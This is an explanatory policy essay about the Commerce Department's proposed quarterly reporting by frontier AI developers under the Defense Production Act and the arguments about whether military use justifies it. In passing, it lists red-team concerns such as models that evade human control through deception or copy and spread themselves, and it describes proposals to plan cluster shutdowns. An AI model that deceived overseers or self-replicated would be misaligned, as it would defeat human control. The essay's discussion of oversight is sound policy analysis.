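# Does military and intelligence use of frontier AI justify government access to developers' information?

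## Background: what the government wants to know, and why the question arose

Armed forces and intelligence agencies increasingly use equipment and software that contain a general-purpose AI model. A company trains the model mostly for civilian customers, who want help with writing, programming or searching through documents. A defense contractor then builds it into a radar, an aid for choosing targets or a tool that helps intelligence analysts sort through intercepted messages. The government using the product did not commission the model and may have no contract with the company that made it. But the government would like information that the company has, such as how the model behaved in testing and how easily someone could steal it.

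In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring the largest AI developers to answer questions like these every quarter. It argued that the defense industry would need their models, so the government needed current information about them. Critics called the proposal overreach, and it never took effect. The dispute continues because the government still wants information about frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) and now seeks it by agreement.

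### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can put to many different uses. The large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. "Dual-use foundation model" is a narrower, legal term. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced it in October 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency behind the 2024 proposal, set out the definition in the Federal Register (2024). A model has to meet all five parts:

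- It learned from broad data, as opposed to, say, radar returns alone.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of its own training data, such as the next word in a text, without people labeling each example.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.
- It applies across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

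The last part of the definition matters most, and the proposal gave three examples. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. A model with safeguards still counted, so a chatbot that refused to discuss pathogens was covered if it had the underlying dangerous ability. Because a developer cannot know for certain what a model will be able to do before training it, the proposal used size as the practical trigger and required reporting for any training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

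The label "dual-use" is a little misleading. It ordinarily describes goods with both civilian and military uses, and *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, explained it that way. The 2023 order instead defined the category by the danger a model poses, whether or not any military uses it. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would qualify even if no defense contractor ever used it, while a model that was excellent at sharpening radar images but endangered nobody would not. The statute the order relied on, however, concerns industry's ability to supply national defense, and much of the later argument comes from that mismatch.

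### What a developer knows, and what the government might do about it

"Developer information" is shorthand for what a company knows about its own models. It covers several kinds of fact:

- **Training plans:** what the company is training now and what it intends to train next.
- **Computing power:** where its large computing clusters are and how much they can do.
- **The weights:** who owns and who possesses the finished model's parameters. Anyone who copies them has the model.
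- **Security:** the physical and digital protections around the weights and the training process.
- **Test results:** above all those from red-team testing, meaning deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, along with whatever the company did in response.
- **Incidents:** thefts, failures and misuse. The 2023 order did not list these by name, though its catch-all for other information on safety, reliability and national security risks could have reached them.

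Some of this information is ordinary business data that is also relevant to security. Test results are different because they describe how a product can fail or do harm, which a rival or an enemy would also find useful.

People in this debate often conflate three things a government might do: receive information, test a model, and control its development or release. To receive information, officials question the company. They have no access to the model and learn only what the company itself has found out. To test a model, the government needs access so that its own staff can run trials. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another Commerce Department body, does this by agreement with developers. Control is the power to decide whether a company may train, export or release a model.

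Officials have blurred the difference between getting information about a model and controlling its release. When the first reporting duty began in January 2024, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told the Associated Press that the government wanted to know systems were safe before release, and that "companies need to meet that bar." Knowing whether a model is safe takes information and perhaps testing, but making a company meet a bar before release is control. There was also no bar yet, since companies did not have to follow any common standard in their tests (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

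A good argument for reporting is therefore not automatically an argument for licensing. Still, it is reasonable to worry that reporting is a first step toward control, since a government that learns of an activity is better placed to restrict it. Dorsey & Whitney (2024), another law firm, told clients that the proposed rule would not itself restrict anything but could lead to further regulation of cross-border AI activity. Winston & Strawn expected the quarterly reports to give the government advance notice of activities that it might want to keep from reaching China.

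### The Defense Production Act and the surveys

The legal tool was the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that American industry could supply the military. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts now in force. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets the president expand production with loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including the government's power under section 705 to demand information from companies.

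In June 2026 President Trump used the Defense Production Act (DPA) for something close to its original purpose. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported that he invoked it to rebuild US munitions supplies, including interceptor missiles, which war with Iran had run down. Presidents of both parties have also used the act for less directly military purposes, such as medical supplies in the COVID-19 pandemic, clean energy and mining. In October 2026 the administration put $42 million of DPA money toward a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

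The act's definition of "national defense" expressly includes energy production, along with homeland security and space. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that administrations subsidize favored industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense." His objection is mainly about money, but it applies easily to questions about AI.

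The act is also temporary. Most of its powers were due to lapse on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to December 11. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) records that the president signed the stopgap law on September 2. A bill to renew the act until 2031 cleared its House committee 41 to 0 in April but had no companion bill in the Senate as of August.

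The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and surveys industries on which defense depends. An industrial base survey is essentially a questionnaire with legal force. Under its rules, BIS must first settle the survey's scope and purpose and check that it does not already have adequate data. A company that receives the survey must answer in full, even if it has promised its customers secrecy. BIS must keep the answers confidential unless it finds that withholding them would harm the national defense. If a company does not reply, BIS can issue a subpoena, and willful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

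Most of these surveys ask routine questions about employment, finances, suppliers, production and research spending, usually for the past three years with a forecast for one more. In a 2025 filing, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected to survey about 28,000 companies a year, with each response taking an average of 11 hours. Military and civilian agencies request the studies, partly because many of them cannot themselves compel companies to reply. The bureau's list of past studies starts with bearings in 1986 and includes parachutes, footwear, rocket propulsion and, in 1994, artificial intelligence.

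The closest precedent for government questions about a foundation model inside a radar is probably the survey of space suppliers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began in 2012 with the Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites. BIS's *U.S. Space Industry 'Deep Dive' Final Dataset Findings* explains that the government had historically seen little of the problems facing the lower levels of that supply network. The government deals with the main contractor but may depend on a firm several contracts away. That firm can be a model developer, just as it can be a maker of valves or circuit boards.

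The space survey studied what an industry could supply, whereas the 2024 proposal would have asked a few very large companies every quarter what they planned to train next and what dangerous abilities they had found in their models. It would have used the industrial survey process for something closer to continuous monitoring.

### From the 2023 order to voluntary access

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models, and from anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster. On January 26, 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. On September 11, BIS published a proposed rule that would have made the one-time survey a quarterly requirement,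 and it took public comments until October 11. Lawyers writing in Inside Government Contracts saw a purchasing motive as well as a regulatory one, because the answers could show officials which capabilities to buy and which gaps to help fill.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. BIS did not finish the rule, which would have added a section 702.7 to the agency's survey regulations. On July 20, 2026, those regulations still ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated online edition of the commerce regulations. BIS does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal either, and seems to have let the proposal drop.

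The instruction to collect this information on an ongoing basis ended in 2025, but the power to ask for it survived. That power comes from Section 705 of the DPA, and a 2012 executive order delegates it to the Commerce Department. In its 2025 filing, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among its recent surveys, presumably the one from January 2024. So long as the DPA remains in force, the bureau could send out another survey without reviving Biden's order.

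The Trump administration then took a different approach. On June 2, 2026, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and states that it creates no licensing requirement. Cooperation, previously compulsory, became voluntary, and the government now sought access to the models themselves, whereas the 2024 proposal had asked for companies' accounts of them.

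### Four positions

Supporters of mandatory reporting on defense grounds say the armed forces will come to depend on frontier AI models, so the government has to know the state of the industry and cannot wait for companies to volunteer information. Critics see this as overreach and reply that a possible military use does not turn a software company into a defense supplier, and that a law about wartime production is a poor basis for supervising AI research. Others think the government can get what it needs through contracts and voluntary testing, and that companies would cooperate better than they would under compulsion. A fourth group wants a legal duty to disclose, but wants legislators to create it openly in a new law based on public safety that applies whether or not the military ever uses the model.

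## The case for mandatory reporting on defense grounds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the fullest version of this case in its 2024 proposal. BIS could have cited only the president's order, but it spent more than a page of the notice explaining why national defense required the information. Its officials probably thought this was necessary because the statute they relied on is about defense.

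### The argument in the notice

BIS made its argument in the Federal Register as continuous prose, but it separates into six steps:

1. AI models are quickly becoming integral to industries that national defense depends on. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use them to improve maneuverability, accuracy and efficiency. Makers of satellites, cameras and radar use them to capture signals and remove noise. Makers of cybersecurity software use them to detect attacks and respond faster.
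2. Dual-use foundation models could improve these products further. Equipment could work in more environments and cope better with unexpected signals, and security software could stop more kinds of attack.
3. Industries and governments around the world are already working to build such models into their defenses.
4. American defense companies must therefore be able to do the same, or they will fall behind foreign competitors.
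5. The government must therefore be ready to act so that these companies can get foundation models made in the United States.
6. To be ready, it needs to know how many US companies are developing these models, plan to develop them or have the hardware to do so, and what the models under development are like.

BIS concluded that it needed to conduct an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry" so that officials would have current information whenever they made policy.

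BIS's wording becomes more confident between step 2, where foundation models "could" help, and step 4, where contractors' ability to integrate them is "essential to the national defense." The evidence in the footnotes falls short of both claims. BIS cited company web pages about products such as a Raytheon sensor and Shield AI's automated pilot, which flew a jet drone, but did not say that any of these products used a foundation model.

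This matters less than it might seem, because the argument is about preparation. Officials who plan for industrial supply have to think about what contractors will want in a few years. If they wait until a radar depends on a particular kind of model, they may find that only one company makes it, or that the company will not sell to the military. BIS did not describe such a shortage or explain how one might arise, which is a real gap, but a reasonable chance of one is enough to support its case.

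However, the six steps justify only fairly modest questions. To judge whether there will be enough models of the right kind, officials need to know who the developers are, what they plan to build and what hardware they have. They do not need to know how a model performed when tested on pathogens. BIS based questions like that on three further decisions it expected the government to face.

### What the government would decide with the answers

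| Decision | Information BIS wanted for it |
|---|---|
| Whether to stimulate the development of foundation models, or support particular types | Number of US companies developing them, planning to or owning the necessary hardware; characteristics of the models under development |
| Which models are reliable enough for defense products | How companies train models to respond to different kinds of input; how they test safety and reliability |
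| Which models are secure enough | The cybersecurity measures around the models; each company's security resources and practices |
| How to prepare for hostile use | Dangerous abilities that developers have found; results of reliability and red-team tests |

The decision about supply is closest to the traditional purpose of industrial surveys. If the reports showed that a dozen companies were planning models for writing and programming, but none was planning a model that could interpret radar returns, officials could decide whether to pay for one.

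BIS reasoned that reliability matters because some defense work leaves little margin for error, and a product that behaves unpredictably there can injure or kill people. Officials could judge from the developers' test results how far contractors should use a given model. Military use supports the request most strongly on reliability, because a contractor can test a finished missile launcher but may know little about how the developer trained the model inside it or which failures the developer has already seen.

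BIS also thought that the government would find it hard to rely on a model without knowing how secure it was against an enemy who might try to disable or manipulate it.

Unlike the others, the last decision does not depend on American forces using the model. BIS wanted the results of any red-team tests of whether a model makes it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, and whether it can find and exploit software flaws, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. The results would help officials decide whether to invest in countermeasures and whether developers had adequate safeguards against theft and misuse. This is probably the strongest reason for collecting test results, and BIS could still present it as a defense reason because the Defense Production Act (DPA) counts homeland security as national defense.

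Senior officials also talked more about danger than about supply when they announced the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez connected the rule to the bureau's long history of industrial surveys, which he described as a way to tell the government about "emerging risks." Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary who signed the notice, described a system for identifying new capabilities at the frontier of research, and neither official mentioned a shortage of models.

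### Thresholds, deadlines and questions

A company could come under the rule by carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or by acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a very large computing cluster. BIS defined training broadly enough to include later stages, such as fine-tuning a model with human feedback, as well as the initial training on broad data. The cluster had to be theoretically capable of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, on machines connected at more than 300 gigabits per second.

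BIS had changed the cluster definition since Biden's order. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, which Chaudhry (2024) wrote for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, quotes the original definition, which set the connection speed at 100 gigabits per second and counted only machines in a single data center. BIS tripled the speed and left out the words about a single data center. Under the proposal, companies would count multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations. They would also exclude from a cluster's theoretical speed any gain from "sparsity," a shortcut in which chips skip zeros and so seem faster.

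These were high thresholds in 2024. A Congressional Research Service estimate put 10^26 operations slightly above what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024). BIS thought the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and expected between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, to cross either threshold. The rule formally covered any US citizen or organization, anyone located in the country, and the foreign branches of US companies, and it counted universities and nonprofits as companies. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and BIS planned a separate survey for them.

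A company above either threshold would email BIS on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 to notify it of the relevant activities, including any planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them all. If BIS found an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it, and BIS could send it back again until it was complete. The company would have seven days to answer requests for clarification, though it could ask for more time.

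BIS had to ask about training plans, the weights, security and red-team results, and about other risks to safety or national security. It could also ask about anything else, because the draft said its questions "may not be limited to" those topics. A company with nothing more to report had to confirm that every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

### One cluster through a year of filings

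Take a cluster that only just crosses the threshold. Its owner could reach the training threshold on it surprisingly quickly:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real clusters run below their theoretical peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilization, the same run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

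Suppose the owner decides in March to have the cluster working by August 1 and to start a 29-day training run on September 1. BIS set no deadlines for itself, so the dates of its actions in this timetable are invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 15 | The company notifies BIS of the cluster and the training run, both planned for before October 15 |
| April 25 | BIS sends its questions |
| May 25 | Answers are due; the model does not exist yet, so they concern plans and security |
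| June 4 | BIS finds the answers incomplete |
| June 18 | Corrected answers are due |
| June 25 | BIS asks for clarification |
| July 2 | The clarification is due |
| July 15 | The company sends its second notice, covering plans up to January 15; BIS can ask more questions |
| September 1–30 | The company trains the model |
| October 15 | The third notice covers the finished run; the company plans no more |
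| October 25 | BIS sends questions, now including ones about the weights and red-team results |
| November 24 | Answers are due |
| January 15 | The company confirms for the first time that it has nothing to report |

Under this timetable, the government learns of the training run four and a half months in advance and gets its first answers more than three months before training begins. This early warning would be useful if officials wanted to know whether American industry would produce a certain kind of model.

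The reporting requirement works less well once training ends. The red-team results are not due until nearly eight weeks later, and the company could release the model in the meantime. Officials worried about a model's reliability in a weapon could probably accept the delay, since contractors take time to build a model into anything. The delay matters more if the concern is public misuse of the model.

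Until July of the third year, the company would keep confirming that it had nothing to report, assuming that it trained no more large models and that keeping the cluster did not count as a new activity. The notice is not quite clear on whether keeping a cluster counts. The draft regulation covers "coming into possession" of a cluster, while elsewhere BIS wrote of organizations that "possess" one.

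The schedule also leaves a gap for decisions the company makes between notices. If it unexpectedly decided on October 16 to train more models of the same size, it could finish three, one after another, before the January notice was due.

### What the January 2024 survey produced

BIS had already asked the questions once, in the January 2024 survey. The day it went out, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that companies would tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and hand over the safety results for review. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review article noted that she did not say what the government might do with the results. A White House fact sheet that month, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), stated more bluntly that the administration had invoked the DPA to "compel developers of the most powerful AI systems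 to report vital information."

BIS later called the survey a pilot. Nine months after it went out, the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) listed what companies had reported: their models' red-team test results, the powerful models they planned to train, and the computing clusters they had that were large enough to train them.

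Little more is public. The department did not name the companies there, say how many there were or describe what it had learned. The DPA's confidentiality rules may explain this, since the field has so few companies that even a summary could identify one. But the department also did not mention any decision it had based on the answers. The survey therefore shows that the government could get this information by demanding it, but not that having it improved the country's defenses.

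### Why a standing duty might beat another survey

BIS could have sent a new survey each year instead, so the case for the rule depends on what a permanent reporting duty adds.

One advantage of the rule is that anyone planning to cross a threshold would have to report it. BIS sent the January survey to developers it had identified, so a company it had overlooked would have received no questions. For a government trying to find out how many developers there are, the rule would be a considerable improvement on the survey.

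Supporters put more weight on how fast the technology changes. In its comment on the rule, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the long-term dangers of AI, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months (MIRI, 2024). At that rate, the results of an annual survey would be more than one halving out of date before the next survey. Once the main training is over, developers can also improve a model in weeks. MIRI cited o1, a new OpenAI model that performed better by doing more computation when it answered a question. A company surveyed in early 2024 could have described o1 only as a plan, if at all. MIRI wanted BIS to keep adjusting the interval between reports to match the length of a typical large training run.

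Officials would also get better at deciding what to ask companies. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, argued that working out what to collect and what it means takes experience, which BIS would gain by doing the work every quarter. He called the rule "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models," which is a broader aim than the one in the notice, but his point about experience also applies to defense planning. Someone who has read four reports from the same company can see what has changed, including plans the company has dropped without saying so, which a single survey would not show.

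Bullock was unimpressed by voluntary disclosure, the alternative at the time. Companies had promised to share some safety information, but they could choose what to share and when. The rule would have let BIS choose the questions and would have carried penalties for refusing to answer. A permanent rule could still be flexible. In its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the youth advocacy group Encode Justice liked that BIS could change both its questions and its thresholds, and proposed that BIS review the thresholds twice a year.

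These are good reasons to prefer regular reports to occasional ones, if the government has a use for the reports. All of these reasons would apply equally well to a reporting system unrelated to defense.

### What supporters wrote about defense

Encode Justice came closest to making the military argument. It wrote that the country would be less able to compete if the armed forces fell behind in adopting AI, and that they could adopt it only if they were confident that frontier models were safe and reliable. On this view, the reports would speed up military use by giving officials test results that help them tell which models are dependable. Without that information, officials would either avoid all the models or take chances.

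In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, expected the reports to help BIS analyze "whether innovation is matching America's military needs." It added the sensible condition that BIS hold regular meetings with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to find out which innovations mattered to the military. Unless BIS knows what the armed forces want, it cannot tell whether developers' plans are missing anything. The draft regulation did not provide for such meetings, though BIS usually conducts its ordinary surveys at the request of the agency that needs the answers.

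Palisade Research, a nonprofit, wanted companies to forecast when they or their rivals would reach certain dangerous capabilities, so that defense planners could prepare. Such forecasts would fit the government's stated purposes fairly well, because planners have to decide whether to invest in defenses against a model before it exists, when there are no red-team results for it yet.

Supporters also thought the rule would place only a small burden on a few rich companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described the requirements as "thoughtfully limited in scope" in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) and expected them to affect few organizations, if any, at first. The Center for AI Policy called the cost minimal compared with that of developing a large model, and BIS estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for all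 the new respondents. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had made a similar point about the January survey. He told the reporter of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review article that it seemed reasonable for the government to know what companies were doing when they were spending billions on training and their chief executives were warning of superintelligence within a couple of years.

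Bullock found that none of the leading developers that commented on the rule objected to mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to make sure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, supported the aim and asked for reports once or twice a year (CCIA 2024). These comments suggest that the companies could accept the rule, but they are weak evidence that the companies welcomed it, because companies sometimes avoid attacking a regulator in public. OpenAI's request for a limit on purpose shows that at least one developer saw a danger in the information being used for other ends.

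### What supporters wanted to add

Most of the nonprofits thought quarterly reports would come too late for the most important events. Encode Justice cited a press report that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a model before release, and that the team had judged the model unsafe after the launch. Under quarterly reporting, BIS might not have heard of this for two and a half months. Encode Justice therefore wanted BIS to be able to demand information in the two weeks before or after a large training run and in the two weeks before a release. MIRI proposed that companies report unplanned training runs within about a week, partly because a developer might otherwise be tempted to start a risky one just after filing. Chaudhry wanted companies to report unforeseen model behavior within a week, and Palisade Research wanted them to report within five days any major improvement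 that posed an imminent security risk. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also asked for reports outside the normal schedule in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

Other suggestions concerned the test results. METR noticed that BIS had listed its red-team subjects in the explanatory part of the notice but not in the regulation itself, and asked BIS to add them. It also pointed out a drafting error in BIS's request that companies describe how they would "improve performance" on red-team tests. If a test measures how well a model helps with biological weapons, a higher score means the model is more dangerous. Chaudhry worried that an average could hide the result that mattered most, and asked for raw data, outliers and anonymous profiles of the testers, including their expertise and any conflicts of interest. He and Palisade Research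 wanted employees to have a confidential way to tell BIS when their company's report was misleading.

Supporters accepted that all this information would be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it. Companies were supposed to send their notices by ordinary email, and METR asked for end-to-end encryption. MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy. The strictest would cover discoveries about how to train models more efficiently, the location of the weights, and cybersecurity details. Test results would go to selected agencies and trusted partners, and only low-risk general information could circulate more widely. MIRI also insisted that the sensitivity of the data did not justify collecting too little of it.

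Some of the requests went well beyond the needs of defense planning. Chaudhry wanted a national registry of large collections of advanced chips, eventually backed by security features that could verify the chips' location. MIRI wanted BIS to ask cluster owners how they would shut their machines down and who could give the order, because the country might need to stop a dangerous AI project. That is a serious reason, but it has little to do with supplying the armed forces. MIRI's request also gives some support to people who suspected that the reports would be a first step toward controlling AI development.

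## The case that this is overreach

Most critics who called the reporting requirement overreach were Republicans in Congress or worked for free-market policy groups. Many of them criticized Biden's order and the January survey before BIS published its national defense argument in September 2024. Their main public forum was a House subcommittee hearing in March 2024, transcribed in *White House Overreach on AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability 2024). In her opening statement, the chair, Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina, asked what any of this had to do with defense production. Three of the four witnesses broadly agreed with her.

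Trade associations commented on the proposed rule that October, mostly to ask BIS to change it. BIS could resolve an objection to quarterly deadlines by asking once a year, but that would not address an objection to using a defense law to question AI companies at all.

The critics had four main complaints, leaving aside whether the law allows such a rule and whether the government could be trusted with the answers.

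### Would the same reasoning cover every industry?

Mace asked the witnesses whether a future government could use the same justification to demand sensitive plans and data from companies in any emerging field. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, both free-market think tanks, said yes. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, said the order offered "no limiting principle." The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, warned in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* that if a president can treat any industry "tangentially related to national defense" as open to central planning, investors everywhere have to allow for that risk.

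BIS's argument about foundation models would apply equally well to steel. Tanks need steel, better steel would improve them, and other countries are improving the steel in their own tanks. By BIS's reasoning, American contractors must therefore be able to get good steel, the government must be ready to help, and officials need to know who makes it and what they plan to make next. The same argument would also work for chips, cloud services and operating systems, all of which go into weapons.

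At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the developers had nothing to do with the country's defense supply chain. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), she conceded that AI was "not tanks and missiles" but grouped it with semiconductors, data centers, satellites and drones, and said "this is all technology." Her answer fairly describes what modern armed forces depend on, but it sets no useful limit on whom the government may question.

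The obvious reply is that the government has questioned ordinary industries for decades. On November 16, 2026, BIS and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) began surveying about 500 companies in additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. They are using section 705, the same power behind the AI proposal. The survey covers capital spending, how heavily companies use their machines, supplies of powder and other raw materials, and software, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). It goes to makers of printers and materials as well as to companies that print parts, and some of them presumably sell mainly to civilian customers. If the government can question all these companies, it is not clear why it cannot question 15 companies about their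 AI models.

Some of the critics do not seem to have known about these surveys. When Representative Tim Burchett asked whether anyone had used the DPA to extract information from companies rather than encourage production, Thierer and Chilson said they were not aware of any earlier case. BIS had been using it to collect information since at least 1986. Their mistake was serious because it made a routine practice look like Biden's invention.

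However, the two departments started the additive manufacturing survey from a specific problem, which the AI proposal lacked. Before the military can use a printed part, somebody has to qualify the raw material, the machine, the software and the finished shape together, which can take years and is hardest on small suppliers. The departments will combine the answers into a joint strategy for speeding this up. In the instructions for another compulsory survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells companies that it regards their forecasts as speculative and wants them only for aggregate statistics. Under the AI rule, BIS would have wanted to know which company was planning which training run, and there would have been little to aggregate with so few companies.

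Supporters also pointed to the high thresholds, which limited how many companies had to report. But the reasoning for requiring reports would have supported lower thresholds equally well. BIS expected the number of companies covered to grow as the technology spread, although it said in the Federal Register that updating the thresholds might hold the number down.

The "no stopping point" argument is weak against industrial surveys in general but much stronger against continuous monitoring of individual companies. Nobody asks steelmakers to report every quarter on the alloys they plan to develop and how a terrorist might misuse them, presumably because steel does not help amateurs make pathogens. That would be a reasonable limit, but it depends on how dangerous the product is, not on military use. Changing the deadlines or thresholds would not answer this objection, which is to the principle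 that military use justifies access.

### No war, no shortage and no end date

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who was drafting AI legislation with the Democratic majority leader, said that on AI "there's not a national emergency," according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*. Mace and Obernolte pointed out that the country was not at war. Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024), in *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, a letter to Congress from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, accused Biden of fabricating "a never-ending crisis."

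The point about war is the weakest part of this case. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center and one of the more careful critiques of the order, quotes the DPA's own aim of meeting defense needs during "peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency." BIS did not need a war to send questionnaires to makers of bearings and footwear. The United States has since fought a war with Iran, but because that war depleted missiles, it has not noticeably strengthened or weakened the case for AI reports.

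Critics had a stronger argument when they said that nothing was in short supply. Chilson told the subcommittee that the United States led the world in AI and that the White House seemed more worried about having too much of it than too little. Mehra noted that the AI market had brought in more than $214 billion in the year after the order. Burchett asked what goods the order directed companies to produce, and Chilson answered that it was documents full of sensitive information. But the same objection applies to every industrial survey, including the one on additive manufacturing, which will not produce any parts either.

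A country can also have plenty of AI and still lack a model that its military can use, which can't be seen from total revenue. But BIS had not identified any such gap. It was asking for permanent reports because one might exist. That possibility is probably enough to justify a survey, but it is a weak reason to impose a reporting duty with no end date.

Mace especially objected that the new powers had "no logical sunset" because AI, if it was an emergency, was not a temporary one. An individual company could eventually stop reporting, but this did not limit the program as a whole. The DPA's own expiry date was only a loose limit, since Congress has kept renewing the act. The reporting duty ended when the next president revoked the order, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Critics could reasonably answer that a power should not depend on who wins the next election.

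Schmidt and Kimbrell wanted presidential determinations under the DPA to lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved them, and to need fresh approval every six months after that. Under the same limits, Congress would have had to vote on the AI rule again after every second quarterly report, which seems too soon to learn whether the reports were useful. But the lack of an end date was still a fault in the 2024 design. BIS could easily have set a limit of two or three years, followed by a public account of what officials had done with the answers, with very little harm to its own aims.

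### Safety regulation under a defense label

Chilson said the order's reporting section "surveils an entire industry segment for various potential risks unrelated to production." Thierer complained that Biden had taken a law meant to encourage production and used it to hold back some kinds of innovation. Mehra thought the information would be more useful for writing future regulations than for producing or protecting anything the military needed. NTU called the arrangement a "backdoor licensing regime."

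There is quite a lot of evidence for this charge, much of it from BIS. The bureau wanted the results of any tests of whether a model could copy or spread itself. AI safety researchers worry a great deal about this, but it is an odd question for a study of industrial capacity. The draft regulation also defined red-team testing as a search for flaws, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs." A cautious company could have read that as a request for its tests for racial bias, which have no obvious connection to military uses such as sharpening radar images.

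Trade association comments also give some idea of what BIS asked in the January 2024 survey. In *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association advised BIS to focus less on a "pause" in development or deployment and more on whether a company had the right safeguards. It added that outside evaluators are usually not in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for release. BIS had apparently asked companies about both subjects, as one would expect a safety regulator to do.

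The order's defenders also weakened their own case by pointing to Congress's inaction. Raimondo suggested to Obernolte that her department was relying on the DPA because Congress had not given it newer tools, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the only witness at the March hearing who supported the order, made a similar point about the lack of legislation. Representative Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that Congress had passed only 31 laws in its current term, half of them to name post offices, and that the president had to act because Congress would not. These are understandable reasons to want some kind of AI regulation, but they have nothing to do with whether the armed forces can get the models they need.

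Supporters can reply that the same fact may matter for both safety and defense. A model that copied itself onto other machines would be dangerous anywhere, especially on a military network, so a contractor would want to know about this ability before installing the model. An enemy might also use it to spread an attack. Even the question about pauses could serve defense, because if a contractor has built a model into a radar, the military has reason to ask what might make the developer stop supporting it. The question about discriminatory outputs is harder to justify on defense grounds.

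Critics sometimes overstated their case, too. Mehra quotes passages about discrimination, worker displacement and the labeling of AI-generated content to argue that the order lacked a real connection to defense. Those passages come from the order's general statements of purpose, and BIS relied on none of them when it explained the reporting rule.

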